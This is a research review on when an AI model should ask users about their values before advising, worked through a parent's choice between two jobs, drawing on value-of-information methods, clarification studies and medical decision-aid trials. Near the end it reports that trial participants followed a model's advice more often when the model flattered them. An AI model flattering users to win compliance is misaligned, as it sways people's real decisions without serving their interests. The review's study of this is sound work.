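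It could easily change which job they take, however. Suppose the parent first says that an hour is worth $20 to them, which favours the better-paid job because it pays just under $26 per extra hour. The assistant then recommends the 36-hour job and says that most people would value the time at $40. If the parent gives this figure a weight of 0.5, they move to $30 and switch to the 36-hour job, despite having stated a view first. A weight of 0.3 would bring them to about $26, where the recommendation changes.

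The parent also can't use the arrangement that worked best on tasks with correct answers. A second radiologist can break a tie over whether a dog has a lung problem because both radiologists are answering the same question. A stranger asked to break a tie between the parent and the assistant would bring their own view of money and family, so if the stranger agreed with the assistant, that wouldn't make them right about the parent. A friend who knows the parent well could help, but mainly by reminding the parent what they care about.

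The parent could be as reluctant to revise a first answer as the radiologists were. If they pick the better-paid job before learning how long the commute is, they may defend that choice against information that ought to change it. Someone who sticks to a wrong first answer on a factual question can eventually discover the mistake, but on a question of value, the parent may take their consistency as a sign that they knew what they wanted all along.

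An assistant may therefore do better to ask for a value early and leave the choice of job until later. The answer to "What would a good week look like?" can guide the assistant's advice without committing the parent to either offer. The assistant can then describe an ordinary week in each job, including the commute and the likely overtime, and ask which way the parent is leaning and why. By then the parent has some evidence of their own, like the shoppers who had read the reviews. Writing out reasons may also help more than ticking an option, as with the assistant that commented on investors' own plans in the study by Reicherts and colleagues. That study didn't compare advice given before and after a judgement, though.

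If the assistant's recommendation conflicts with what the parent said, the assistant should say so and explain why. The patients who switched drugs in the 2016 experiment saw only a sentence naming the doctor's choice, so they had to guess whether the doctor knew something about the drugs or just didn't share their dislike of a particular side effect. An assistant can say, "You're leaning towards the better-paid job, but you also said you want to be home by six, and people there usually leave at seven." The parent can check when people leave and still decide that the money is worth the later hours.

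## When a question is worth asking

Every question takes the user time to read and answer, so an assistant needs a way to decide which ones to ask. Decision theorists use the value of information, which is the expected quality of the best choice after hearing the answer, minus the expected quality of the best choice now. The assistant should ask a question if this improvement is worth the user's time.

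If *U*(*a*, *v*) is how well option *a* suits someone with values *v*, then

value of a question = E[ max_*a* E[*U*(*a*, *v*) | answer] ] − max_*a* E[*U*(*a*, *v*)]

Here E is an average weighted by probability, and max_*a* picks the option with the highest average. To get the first term, the assistant finds the best option for each possible answer, then averages the results, weighted by how likely each answer is. To get the second, it finds the option that does best on average without knowing the answer.

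### Working it out for the two jobs

Suppose the assistant knows that the parent cares most about either money or time, but not which. It scores how well each job would suit them in each case:

| What the parent values | $90,000 job | 36-hour job |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 10 | 4 |
| Time | 2 | 8 |

If the parent is equally likely to value money or time, both jobs score 6 on average, so the assistant has no reason to prefer either. If it asks and the answer is always right, it can recommend the better-paid job to a parent who values money, for a score of 10, and the 36-hour job to one who values time, for a score of 8. The average is then 9, so asking raises it by 3 points.

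Suppose the assistant is already 90% sure that the parent values money, perhaps from earlier conversations. If it recommends the better-paid job without asking, the average score is 9.2 (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2). A perfect answer would raise this to 9.8 (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8), so the question is worth only 0.6. If the effort of answering takes 1 point off the parent's score, the assistant should ask in the first case but not in this one. That policy gives the best average score, but when the assistant doesn't ask, one parent in ten ends up with a job worth 2 points to them instead of one worth 8.

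People also give answers that don't match their values, because they misread the question or haven't thought about it. Suppose the odds are even again and the answer is right 80% of the time. When the parent says "money", the better-paid job scores 8.4 on average (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2). When they say "time", the 36-hour job scores 7.2 (0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 4). The average of the two is 7.8, so the question is worth 1.8. If the answer is right only half the time, the question is worth nothing, because the assistant learns no more from it than from a coin toss.

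An answer that is right 80% of the time is also worth nothing if the assistant is already 90% sure that the parent values money. Out of 100 such parents, 90 value money, and 18 of those will say "time" by mistake. The other 10 value time, and 8 of them will say so. Only 8 of the 26 who say "time" mean it, so the assistant would recommend the better-paid job whatever the parent said. With these scores, an answer would have to be right more than 90% of the time to change the recommendation.

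A question is therefore worth more when a wrong choice would be much worse for the user than the right one, when the assistant is unsure what the user values, and when it can trust the answer. If the choice were between two films and every score were a tenth as large, a perfect answer at even odds would be worth only 0.3. But a question is useless if no answer would change the advice, however high the stakes. GPT-5.2 often asked such questions in COSHOP, the shopping benchmark, to confirm something the user had already made clear.

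A good compromise can also make a question less valuable. Suppose the better-paying firm lets the parent leave at five and finish work later in the evening. This arrangement is worth 9 to someone who values money and 7 to someone who values time. If the parent is equally likely to be either, recommending it without asking scores 8 on average, so a perfect answer adds only 1 point instead of 3. An assistant that looks for better options may therefore need to ask less.

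The calculation depends on how sure the assistant should be, so it will be wrong if the assistant overestimates how well it knows the user, as the language model in Arcanjo and colleagues' study did. An assistant that is 90% sure when it should be 50% sure will skip a question worth 3 points because it calculates the value as 0.6. It may also dismiss a parent's honest answer as a mistake.

### Assistants that do the calculation

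*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has language models estimate these quantities during a conversation. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want, then estimates how much each possible answer to several questions would improve its final choice. It asks the question with the highest estimated value, and stops when no question's value exceeds a fixed penalty for asking.

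The researchers tested the value-of-information method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flights and online shopping, without live users. In 18 of 20 conditions, it did at least as well as the best alternative, even though they had tuned each alternative to the task. The alternatives included asking a set number of questions and asking until the model's confidence was high enough. The confidence rule, however, ignores the stakes. In one comparison, a correct guess about an animal earned 1 point and a correct diagnosis earned 10, while each question subtracted 0.05. The value-of-information method kept asking about the diagnosis for several rounds after the confidence rule had stopped.

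The value-of-information method did worse when the penalty for asking questions was very high. In one version of the guessing game, each question took 0.20 off the score. The method scored −0.96, while an assistant that asked nothing scored 0, so the method's questions must have lost more points than they gained. The models' probabilities were less accurate for diseases than for animals, which may have contributed.

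Sometimes an assistant can learn as much by giving its best answer and waiting for a correction as by asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares the value of asking with the value of acting now and perhaps acting again after the user objects. In tests on ambiguous factual questions, with a language model playing the user, the system asked fewer questions when the user could correct a wrong answer. It also needed fewer clarifications overall, counting corrections. The other methods tested on the same small model did not adapt in this way.

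In another test, the system planned household tasks, such as making an omelette, for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as avoiding dairy milk. When given other users' preferences as examples, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask questions asked roughly five times as many questions but satisfied 44%.

Drafting a recommendation before asking about values makes sense when correcting a wrong draft is easier than answering questions first. While both offers are open, the parent can reject a draft in one sentence, so a wrong one does little harm. After they have turned down an offer, the same mistake does much more harm. But the parent may accept a draft just because it sounds reasonable, unlike the simulated users, who had a definite intention and objected when an answer didn't meet it.

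Both systems also look only one question ahead, which can make them stop too soon. For the earlier assistant, which is 90% sure the parent values money and gets answers that are right 80% of the time, one question is worth nothing. But if it asks two questions whose errors are independent, and the parent says "time" both times, the chance that they value time rises to 64% and the recommendation changes. This happens for one parent in ten. The pair of questions is worth about 0.17 points, but an assistant that judges each question separately would never ask the first one.

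### What models do when they decide for themselves

Most assistants don't calculate anything like this. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose et al., 2025) tested how well they decide when to ask. At each turn of a conversation, a model could either ask about one more preference or answer the problem. The study gave 21 models problems in subjects such as maths, medicine and social reasoning, and used a language model to play users who wanted the answer explained in a particular way. These simulated users replied truthfully but volunteered nothing.

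Each user cared about a few features of the explanation, with weights that added up to 1. A judge model rated the final answer on each feature, and the score was the weighted average of those ratings. For example, if a patient gives reassurance a weight of 0.7 and plain language 0.3, an answer rated 4 for reassurance and 2 for plain language scores 3.4. Asking about reassurance is therefore likely to be more useful than asking about plain language, unless the model can already predict the patient's reply.

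The models could take up to five turns but asked only about 1.5 questions on average. In 61 of 210 combinations of model and test (29%), the answers suited users less well than the same model's unpersonalised answers. Models that asked more questions tended to do better. But when models had to ask a fixed number of questions, asking more improved results in social reasoning and worsened them in maths and science.

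In theory, a question that takes no time or effort can't make the expected result worse if the assistant uses the answer well, since it can ignore an answer that doesn't help. These models often didn't use the answers well. Their accuracy was 65.2% without personalisation, 61.8% when they were given the user's preferences, and 60.1% when they had to ask for them, so most of the loss seems to come from trying to follow the preferences.

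These problems had correct answers, and the preferences were about how to explain them. In the job decision, the parent's values help determine which answer is best, so the results don't show that learning those values would make the advice worse. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, though newer models haven't necessarily solved the problem by reasoning for longer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that models generally asked for less clarification when their reasoning effort was increased, and seemed to spend the extra effort on the answer.

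Models also differ on what is worth finding out. In *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, De Lima and Yang (2026) distinguish the amount of information in an answer from its value. For example, a recruiter could ask a candidate whether they would relocate or whether they prefer coffee to tea. If the recruiter is equally unsure of both answers, each can provide the same amount of information, but only the first is likely to matter to the recruiter.

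The researchers showed 11 open-weight models short arguments on controversial topics and measured how strongly each model judged them worth pursuing for a given purpose. Correlations between the models' judgements mostly ranged from 0.2 to 0.6. In simulated interviews of 100 steps, each model then chose which of a person's possible views to ask about next. Phi-4-mini, a small model, stayed on each topic longer and covered about 23 topics per interview, while a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model switched topics more often and covered about 45.

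The models didn't reliably avoid repeating themselves either. When the instructions said repeated information was less valuable, seeing the history lowered the Qwen model's average score for near-repeats of something the person had already confirmed from 0.82 to 0.26. Without that instruction, seeing the history barely changed the score (0.90 to 0.89). Some smaller models didn't lower their scores for repeats even with the instruction.

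Because the interviews didn't end in a decision, and the simulated person confirmed or didn't confirm each view at random, the study can't show which model asked the most useful questions. But it suggests that the choice of model could affect which of the parent's values come up. One assistant might ask repeatedly about pay, while another briefly covers pay, family, commuting and colleagues.

### Learning which questions to ask

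A developer can also work out in advance which questions tend to be useful. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* describes a system that learns from complete preference profiles which preferences go together. With a new user, it asks about a preference that should reveal a lot about the others, updates its estimates by Bayes' rule, and predicts the whole profile, including preferences it never asked about. For example, if a user dislikes a conversational tone, it may next ask whether they want formal definitions, but if they like that tone, it may ask about humour instead.

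The researchers tested the system on simulated users from PrefDisco, so this test also dealt with preferences about explanations. On their scale, an answer written with no information about the user scored 0, and one written with the full profile scored 100. After five questions, the system scored between 77 and 87 on the four sets of problems. A language model trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error) to ask questions scored between 55 and 76. On the maths problems, that model asked every user the same questions regardless of their answers.

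However, a system that asked nothing and assumed every user had average preferences scored between 72 and 82. The five questions therefore added only about 4 to 6 points. Choosing them adaptively instead of at random saved about one question per user. Most of the benefit came from knowing what people generally want, which takes no effort from the user.

An average will probably serve people less well when they have opposing values. If half of parents value money and half value time, the assistant can know this exactly and still score only 6 out of a possible 9 on the two jobs. The system also chose questions by how much they revealed about the whole profile, without checking whether the answers would change its response. That method suits explaining a maths problem, where many features can vary at once, better than choosing between two offers.

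Montazeralghaem and colleagues trained a model to ask about people's taste in films. They started with a complete written profile of each viewer and removed one piece of information at a time, most specific first. The model then learned to ask the question that would recover each missing piece. In conversation, it tended to ask about genre and decade first, then directors, and finally details such as special effects.

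In testing, the model rebuilt profiles from a simulated viewer's answers to up to ten questions. On a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1, the rebuilt profiles scored 0.68, up from 0.40 before training. But the score rises with any detail the model recovers, even one that wouldn't change which film to recommend. The same model could score well by asking the parent dozens of accurate but useless questions about offices.

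*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) uses the value of information to train an assistant, then tests it on real people. In the paper's example, someone asks for a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask about the food or the wood of the table, and the table probably matters more if the picture is for a furniture catalogue.

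To train the assistant, the researchers hid some details from long descriptions of photographs and rewarded it for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. With one question allowed per hidden detail, it recovered 78% of the details, up from 28% before training. The gain came from asking better questions, since the share it recovered without questions stayed at about 14%.

In the study with real people, 76 participants completed 456 rounds. In each round, they tried to get an image generator to reproduce a photograph, and they could stop answering questions whenever they liked. They answered an average of 2.8 questions with the trained assistant and 4.9 with the untrained one, yet the trained assistant's pictures were closer to the photographs. Rounds with the trained assistant were also shorter, at 440 seconds compared with 534.

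This is the best evidence here that training can produce more useful questions for real people, but the task left out the hardest part of the parent's decision. Participants could look at the photograph throughout, so they always knew their goal. M R and colleagues say their results may not apply to people whose preferences are uncertain or still changing.

### How many questions people will answer

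Participants in the photograph study could answer up to 15 questions per round, but the median was 3. People who tested shopping systems answered far more. In *Learning to Ask* (2024), 26 crowd workers answered an average of 9 questions to help a system find each product. The 53 paid participants in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020) answered an average of 11.4, and the 21 crowd workers in *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (2020) answered 15.

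In *Learning to Ask*, participants said they would accept an average of 6 questions, three fewer than they had answered. Half the participants in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* were willing to answer 6 to 10, while 71% of those in *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* were willing to answer 10 to 20. All three studies gave people a target product and used crowd workers, who may be more patient than someone with a decision to make.

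The kind of question probably matters more than the number. In *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems*, the median answer took five seconds. Participants in the photograph study had to do much more. The trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer than the untrained assistant's, and people's answers were about 17 words longer. People answered fewer questions with the trained assistant but read and wrote more words in total (267 against 195). The parent might need several minutes to answer a single question like "What would a good week look like?"

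Easy questions don't always get reliable answers, either. People answered correctly 95% of the time in *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems*, but only 77% of the time in *Learning to Ask*, where they were unsure 11% of the time and wrong 12% of the time. These questions were about a product the researchers had assigned, so they could check the answers. Nobody can check this way whether the parent really values time more than money, so an assistant can't easily tell whether to treat the answer as 80% or 95% reliable.

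There is also no agreed way to convert this effort into points. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, while Nguyen-Hien and colleagues apply none to short messages and progressively larger ones to longer messages. Neither penalty accounts for privacy, although Dong and colleagues warn that useful questions may ask for sensitive information. A question about the parent's savings, for example, asks them to disclose private information as well as spend time answering.

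Answering one question can also leave people with less attention for other questions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers agents that work on several tasks for the same person. If an agent looks for missing information itself, the person has more attention left for the other tasks. Similarly, the assistant advising the parent could look up the commute and the tax itself, and save its questions for what only the parent can tell it.

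### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes that asking a question doesn't change the parent's values. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues state this assumption when they prove that acting on a free answer is never worse, on average, than acting without it. Their proof requires questions to "change only information", so that each option is worth the same to the user before and after being asked. But the experiment with the shopping agent showed that asking about an attribute can make it count for more in people's choices.

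Questions about savings might lead a parent who valued time to put money first. The better-paid job would then be worth 10 points by the parent's new values but only 2 by the old ones. The formula doesn't specify which score to use, so we can't use it to tell whether the questions were worth asking.

Questions can also change how carefully people check the advice that follows. Zheng and colleagues tested this with 180 people making everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or a flat. Half answered two questions about their preferences before the assistant replied. This half found the questions useful and not much effort, and felt that the assistant understood them better. But they spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each reply, compared with 81 seconds for the other half.

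Some replies contained a planted mistake that broke one of the person's stated requirements, such as a lock that would arrive after the deadline. People who had answered questions accepted 52% of these replies unchanged, compared with 39% for people who had not. They also accepted more of the correct replies (76% against 61%), so they seem to have become more accepting in general. They accepted mistakes more often in parts of the plan that a question had covered (60%) than in other parts (43%).

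The assistant might ask the parent about evenings, for example, and then recommend the 36-hour job without noticing that the salary won't cover the rent. A parent who feels understood may not notice either. As a rough estimate of the loss, suppose that one recommendation in five contains a mistake that loses 5 points, and that asking makes the parent 13 percentage points more likely to accept it. Asking then loses an average of 0.13 points (0.2 × 0.13 × 5). That is small for a question worth 3 points, but about a fifth of the value of one worth 0.6. Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants do extra checks on the parts of a reply that build on the user's answers.

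The formula can also undervalue a question because it leaves out what the user gains from thinking about the answer. M R and colleagues point out that questions can draw people's attention to something they have overlooked and give them more say in the result. After answering, the parent might get the same recommendation but understand it better, or might think of asking for a four-day week while describing what they would miss. Systems that calculate the value of a question count the time spent answering only as a drawback, though it may be the most useful part of the conversation for someone choosing a job. An assistant that is already confident in its recommendation could give it immediately and also offer the question, leaving the parent to decide whether it is worth thinking about.

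## Whether asking about values leads to better decisions

To calculate how useful a question is, an assistant needs a score for how well each job would suit the parent. Nobody can look that score up, so researchers who test whether asking helps need some other sign that a person decided well. Most of this research comes from medicine and uses four signs: the choice matches the person's stated values, they feel comfortable making it, they don't regret it, and they end up better off.

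### Four signs of a good decision

Researchers call a match between choice and values *values congruence*. They ask people what matters to them, work out which option those answers favour, and count how many people choose something else. A parent who rates free evenings above pay and then takes the 50-hour job would count as incongruent. Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021), in an expanded review also called *Clarifying Values*, want every trial of a values exercise to report this outcome. But they acknowledge that researchers disagree about how to measure what matters to people, and even about whether it can be measured.

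Whether a patient's choice matches his reported values can depend on when researchers ask about them. Fagerlin and colleagues describe a study of men with early prostate cancer who used a decision aid. Within a few hours, almost all of them had changed their account of which treatment features affected their decision, although they had already talked to two specialists.

Decisional conflict is a person's discomfort with a decision they are about to make. The questionnaire used to measure it asks whether they feel informed, supported, certain and clear about their values. Because it measures feelings, a parent who wrongly believes that the better-paid job involves no overtime could get an excellent score. Witteman and colleagues warn researchers not to treat feeling clear about one's values as evidence that one has chosen in line with them.

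Measuring regret means asking people later, preferably after a long delay, questions such as whether they would make the same choice again. Their answers depend partly on luck. The parent could choose sensibly and still regret the choice because the firm closes a year later.

Most people hope a good decision will improve their well-being, but well-being is the hardest of the four measures to trace back to the decision. Questionnaires about mood, sleep and anxiety also reflect everything else that happens to a person. None of the four is enough alone, and they can disagree. For example, a parent who takes the 36-hour job because family comes first may be short of money and more anxious, yet have chosen in line with their values.

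### How the exercises work

The simplest values exercises ask people to rate how much each feature of the options matters to them, but people can rate everything highly. In *Recognizing difficult trade-offs*, a survey of about 800 patients in family practices, the median rating was 10 out of 10 both for living as long as possible and for being comfortable and suffering as little as possible. Some ratings were very weakly related to the treatment people said they wanted. Similarly, if a parent honestly rates both pay and free evenings 10, those ratings don't help an assistant choose between two jobs.

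Ranking forces people to put one thing above another. *Features of Computer-Based Decision Aids*, a review with meta-analyses, found that exercises of this kind improved the quality of decisions, whereas rating could fail when people scored everything the same. But a ranking doesn't show how far apart two items are. Someone who ranks evenings first may value them slightly more than the next item, or much more.

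Trade-off tasks are meant to measure that distance. In van Til, Peay and colleagues' *A Systematic Review of Quantitative Health Preference Methods to Support Value Clarification* (2026), the most common method was adaptive conjoint analysis, which 16 of the 50 studies used. The person sees pairs of imaginary options and says which they prefer, and a program uses each answer to choose the next pair. Another method, the threshold technique, changes one feature of an option until the person's preference switches. An assistant could raise the pay of the 50-hour job until the parent preferred it, although the experiments on arbitrary prices suggest that the starting figure would affect where they switched.

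Multicriteria decision analysis uses the weights a person gives to each feature to calculate how well each option suits them. One way to get the weights is swing weighting. The parent imagines a job with the worst pay, hours and prospects on offer ($72,000 a year, 50 hours a week and poor prospects) and says which feature they would improve first. Suppose they choose the hours. Cutting the week from 50 hours to 36 gets 100 points, and they score the other improvements against it, giving 40 points to the extra $18,000 and 20 to better prospects. Out of the total of 160 points, hours carry 62.5% of the weight, pay 25% and prospects 12.5%.

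| Feature | Weight | $90,000 job | 36-hour job | Four-day week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours (50 down to 36) | 62.5 | 0 | 62.5 | 44.6 |
| Pay ($72,000 up to $90,000) | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Better prospects | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Total | 100 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 57.1 |

The four-day week at the better-paying firm is 40 hours long. That achieves 10 of the 14 hours of possible reduction, so the option gets 10/14 of the weight for hours. The 36-hour job scores higher overall.

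The parent may still feel drawn to the four-day week, because the table has no row for a free weekday. If they add one and give it 40 points, the totals become 30 for the $90,000 job, 50 for the 36-hour job and about 66 for the four-day week. The new row reverses the result, though it may count some of the benefit of shorter hours twice, which van Til and colleagues warn designers to avoid. Only three of the studies they reviewed let people add their own features. An assistant that works through the sum in conversation could let the parent add a row whenever they think of one.

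In ISPOR's *Decision Aids Increasingly Use Quantitative Preference Activities to Support Patients’ Clinical Decisions* (2026), a statement from the health economics society that sponsored the review, van Til points out that researchers originally used these methods to measure the preferences of whole populations. The methods were not designed for individuals. Careless answers tend to average out in a survey of a thousand people, but when the methods are used to advise one parent, a careless answer directly affects the recommendation.

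### The problem of circular evidence

Suppose the parent sees these totals and takes the job with the highest one. If a researcher then uses the same weights to judge whether the choice matched the parent's values, it is bound to match, even if the parent was distracted and gave the wrong weights. An exercise that persuaded everyone to adopt arbitrary weights and choose accordingly would get a perfect score for congruence.

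Witteman and colleagues raise a version of this worry about their own results, suggesting that multicriteria methods may do well on congruence because they explicitly show people which option fits their stated values. Witteman's earlier experiments, in which people imagined choosing between two operations for colon cancer, fit this explanation. Rating scales alone made people more comfortable with the decision but didn't change how often they chose in line with their values. Congruence improved when the tool also used the ratings to show which operation fit best.

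The tool may have helped people by connecting their values to particular treatments, which the survey of family practice patients suggests they struggle to do themselves. It is also possible that people did what the screen suggested. Both explanations would produce the same figures, so to tell them apart, researchers would have to measure values separately, with a different method and preferably on a different day.

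Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, show how hard a fair comparison is. They asked 282 people with a history of other cancers to imagine choosing between surgery and precisely targeted radiotherapy for early lung cancer. Everyone read the same information. One group then went straight to a questionnaire, one first ranked six features of the treatments, and one first compared 12 pairs of unlabelled treatments. The program told this third group which features seemed to matter most to them, but not which treatment fit their answers.

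Neither exercise reduced decisional conflict overall or made people feel clearer about their values. The group that compared pairs did choose in line with their values more often than the group with no exercise. But the researchers worked out people's values from the pairs in one group and from a ranking in the other. They also added this measure of whether choices matched values after collecting the data.

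The group with no exercise ranked the features after stating a preference. That order would normally favour this group, since people may rank features in a way that justifies what they have just chosen. The order of the tasks is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but the different measures still could.

### What the trials found

Fagerlin and colleagues found 13 trials that compared decision support with and without a values exercise. The results were mixed. Five of the eight trials that examined how people made their decisions found an improvement, and none of the 13 suggested that the exercises made outcomes worse.

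Witteman and colleagues screened 30,648 records and found 33 articles describing trials of 43 exercises. They compared actively completing an exercise with either doing no exercise or being given a description of the options and encouraged to think about them.

Eleven trials reported the share of people who chose against their stated values. The exercises reduced that share by 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 6). If 20 people in 100 would otherwise have chosen against their values, about 16 would do so after an exercise. Only 28% of the variation between trials seemed to reflect real differences rather than chance, so the results were fairly consistent.

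In the fourteen trials with complete data on decisional conflict, it fell by an average of a fifth of a standard deviation, which researchers usually call a small effect. The trials differed more on this outcome, with 67% of the variation reflecting real differences between them, so the average is of little use for predicting what any particular exercise will do.

Multicriteria decision analysis improved congruence more than the other methods did, but it had no clear advantage in reducing decisional conflict. Showing people which option fits their values may not be the only reason for its success, because other exercises that do this didn't do significantly better across the pooled trials. Neither did exercises that force people to make trade-offs. However, the five studies that compared exercises directly tended to favour showing people the fit. With so few trials in each group, I would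 treat the advantage of multicriteria decision analysis as a reason to test these methods further.

About half of the 43 trials involved real decisions, and hypothetical ones heavily influenced the main results. Witteman and colleagues found no sign that the effects depended on whether the decision was real. Still, a patient about to have surgery might be less easily guided by a score than someone imagining cancer, who has nothing to lose by following it.

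Van Til and colleagues are less positive. They looked only at exercises that produce numbers, and found the evidence that these improve decisions "sparse and mixed". Of seven comparative studies that measured decisional conflict, three found that the exercise reduced it. They also couldn't confirm that showing people more about their own preferences leads to choices that fit those preferences better.

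The two reviews disagree less than they seem to. Van Til and colleagues thought the studies were too different to combine, so they counted how many found an effect. Small trials often miss a small effect, so their results can look mixed even if the effect is real. Pooling the trials can detect it, but only by assuming they measured roughly the same thing. A benefit of about four people in a hundred is consistent with both reviews.

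The figures for complete decision aids are more impressive. According to *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, people who used one were 1.75 times as likely as people who received usual care to make an informed choice that matched their values. They also scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge and about 8 points better on a scale of how clear they felt about their values. But the aids also supply information, and usual care might be no more than a general leaflet, so much of the benefit could come from the information rather than from asking about values. The trials found no difference in regret.

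A difference in regret may take time to appear. Feldman-Stewart and colleagues (2012) gave 156 men with newly diagnosed prostate cancer a decision aid, either with or without exercises for ranking and weighting what mattered to them. Decisional conflict fell in both groups, which gave no sign that the exercises helped. Later, the men who had done the exercises felt better prepared for the decision and regretted it less, but the difference in regret appeared only after a year. Witteman and colleagues summarise effects on regret for five trials, including this one. Three found less regret and two found no change.

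A values exercise might help later because it gives people reasons they can remember. If the parent takes the 36-hour job and misses a promotion two years later, they may regret the choice less because they remember deciding that bedtime mattered more. This is speculation, but if the benefit exists, an assistant couldn't detect it by asking whether the conversation was helpful.

### Asking in conversation

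Most of these exercises are worksheets or programs, whereas an assistant would usually ask in conversation. Witteman and colleagues classed trials of this approach as "open discussion", and the results were not strong. In one, by Epstein and colleagues (2018), 99 people with advanced cancer discussed what they wanted from their care. Communication with their doctors improved, but decisional conflict didn't, and the discussions increased distress.

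A trial by Kennedy and colleagues (2002) of 894 women choosing a treatment for heavy periods is more encouraging. Information alone didn't change which treatments they had. When the women also talked about what mattered to them, fewer had the more invasive treatment, they were more satisfied, and their care cost less overall. This is some of the best evidence that asking about values can change real decisions and that facts alone may not. The women's higher satisfaction and slightly better self-reported health suggest that the new decisions were better, but don't prove it.

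People may also talk themselves into the wrong priorities. Fagerlin and colleagues mention research outside medicine in which people who reasoned about pros and cons focused on whatever was easiest to put into words and neglected what would have satisfied them in the long run. The parent can explain an $18,000 pay gap more easily than why one office felt friendlier. Fagerlin and colleagues caution that these studies mostly used familiar or imaginary choices, so the results may not apply to new and complicated decisions.

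### Before or after the information

Nearly all of this evidence concerns questions that people answered after learning about their options. Only 3% of the exercises in Fagerlin and colleagues' review came before the information. Van Til and colleagues say people usually get educational material first, then do the exercise, then decide. The trials therefore can't show that an assistant should ask about values before it explains anything.

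In 2013, Fagerlin and colleagues listed as an open question whether a decision aid should describe every option and then ask what matters, or ask first and show only the options that fit. They point out that people need to know something about the options to realise that a particular value is relevant. Neither of the later reviews describes a trial that gave some people a values exercise before the information and others the same exercise after it. Such a trial could exist but have been left out of Witteman and colleagues' review, which included comparisons between exercises only if the methods themselves were distinctly different.

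The reviews don't describe a trial that compared asking about values before a recommendation with asking afterward. Decision aids normally avoid recommending anything, and the experiment that gave psychiatric patients their doctor's recommendation early or late didn't ask about their values. But some exercises resemble an assistant that asks first and then recommends. In 18 of the studies that van Til and colleagues reviewed, the tool used people's answers to show how well real treatments suited them, sometimes with a phrase such as "your best match is". Most of these studies had no comparison group. To find out whether asking first helps, researchers would need to compare such a tool with one that recommends without asking.

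The parent has already read both offers, so a question about values at the start of the conversation comes after they have most of the information. The medical trials support asking then more strongly than asking someone who knows nothing about the options yet.

### A trial of personal advice from an assistant

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a large trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, of what happens after people get personal advice from a language model. The trial included 2,302 UK adults, broadly representative of the population. Each chose to focus on health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about either a personal problem or, in a comparison group, a hobby or interest.

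Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the assistant's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had discussed a hobby. People followed career advice somewhat less often than health advice (65% against 73%). More than 60% followed advice even when a model rated the stakes as high. These figures are self-reported, and "advice" could be anything from going to bed earlier to leaving a job.

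Half of the assistants that advised on problems also received personal information about the user, including demographics, well-being questionnaire scores and answers to the questions about the chosen topic. People followed these assistants' advice slightly more often (77.7% compared with 73.6%). They also reported slightly higher well-being at the follow-up, by 0.05 on a combined score (95% interval 0.01 to 0.08). For comparison, right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than people who had discussed a hobby.

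That early difference had disappeared by the follow-up, when well-being was about the same whether people had discussed a problem or a hobby. Even personalised advice did no better than talking about a hobby. Luettgau and colleagues think personalising the advice probably offset some of the discomfort of discussing a problem but didn't make people better off overall.

The trial measured the effect of letting the assistant use more of the user's answers, not the effect of asking, because everyone answered the questions before the researchers assigned them to a group. If answering helped people think, it helped both groups equally. The contrast between the two kinds of assistant was also incomplete, because the instructions for the assistants without personal information still included the topic, one question and the user's answer to it, and any assistant could learn more during the conversation.

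The questions were also mostly about problems. The careers list asked whether people felt insecure in their job, had been bullied or were overdue for promotion. An assistant with those answers would have information about what was wrong, but possibly not about whether the person would give up pay for more time at home. Knowing someone's values could help more than knowing their problems, or less.

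A higher rate of following advice doesn't show that the advice was better. Personal details can make a suggestion more persuasive as well as more practical. In an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow advice from conversations in which the assistant flattered them more. The researchers didn't know what each person valued, so they couldn't check whether the extra advice people followed suited them.

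Another part of the trial comes closer to testing the effect of asking questions within a conversation. Half of the advice-giving assistants had instructions to make sure they understood the person's problem and aspirations, follow up where needed, summarise what they had heard and check that it was right. People were no more likely to follow these assistants' advice, and their well-being was no better. But these assistants also had instructions to give only evidence-based advice, check for risks and refer people to experts, and these other changes could have masked any benefit from asking.

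A direct test would need people with a real decision to make, such as which of two jobs to accept. One group's assistant would recommend a job straight away, while the other group's would first ask what mattered to them. The researchers would have to measure everyone's values separately, without showing either assistant the answers, and contact people again after at least a year.

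## What assistants are told to do and what they do

People already ask assistants which of two jobs to take, so companies have had to decide, without waiting for such a trial, when an assistant should ask, guess or take a position. OpenAI publishes its decisions in the Model Spec, a long document describing how it wants its models to behave, which it trains them to follow.

### The safe guess

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) says that when a user's intent is unclear, the assistant should give "a robust answer or a safe guess if it can", state its assumptions, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". It should also presume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, which spares them trivial questions.

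This works well when most people want the same thing. Someone who pastes in an error message almost certainly wants an explanation of it. But reasonable people could choose either of the two jobs the parent is considering, so the assistant can't safely guess which one the parent would prefer. It can still give an answer that holds whatever the parent values, such as a recommendation that depends on how much an hour of free time is worth to them.

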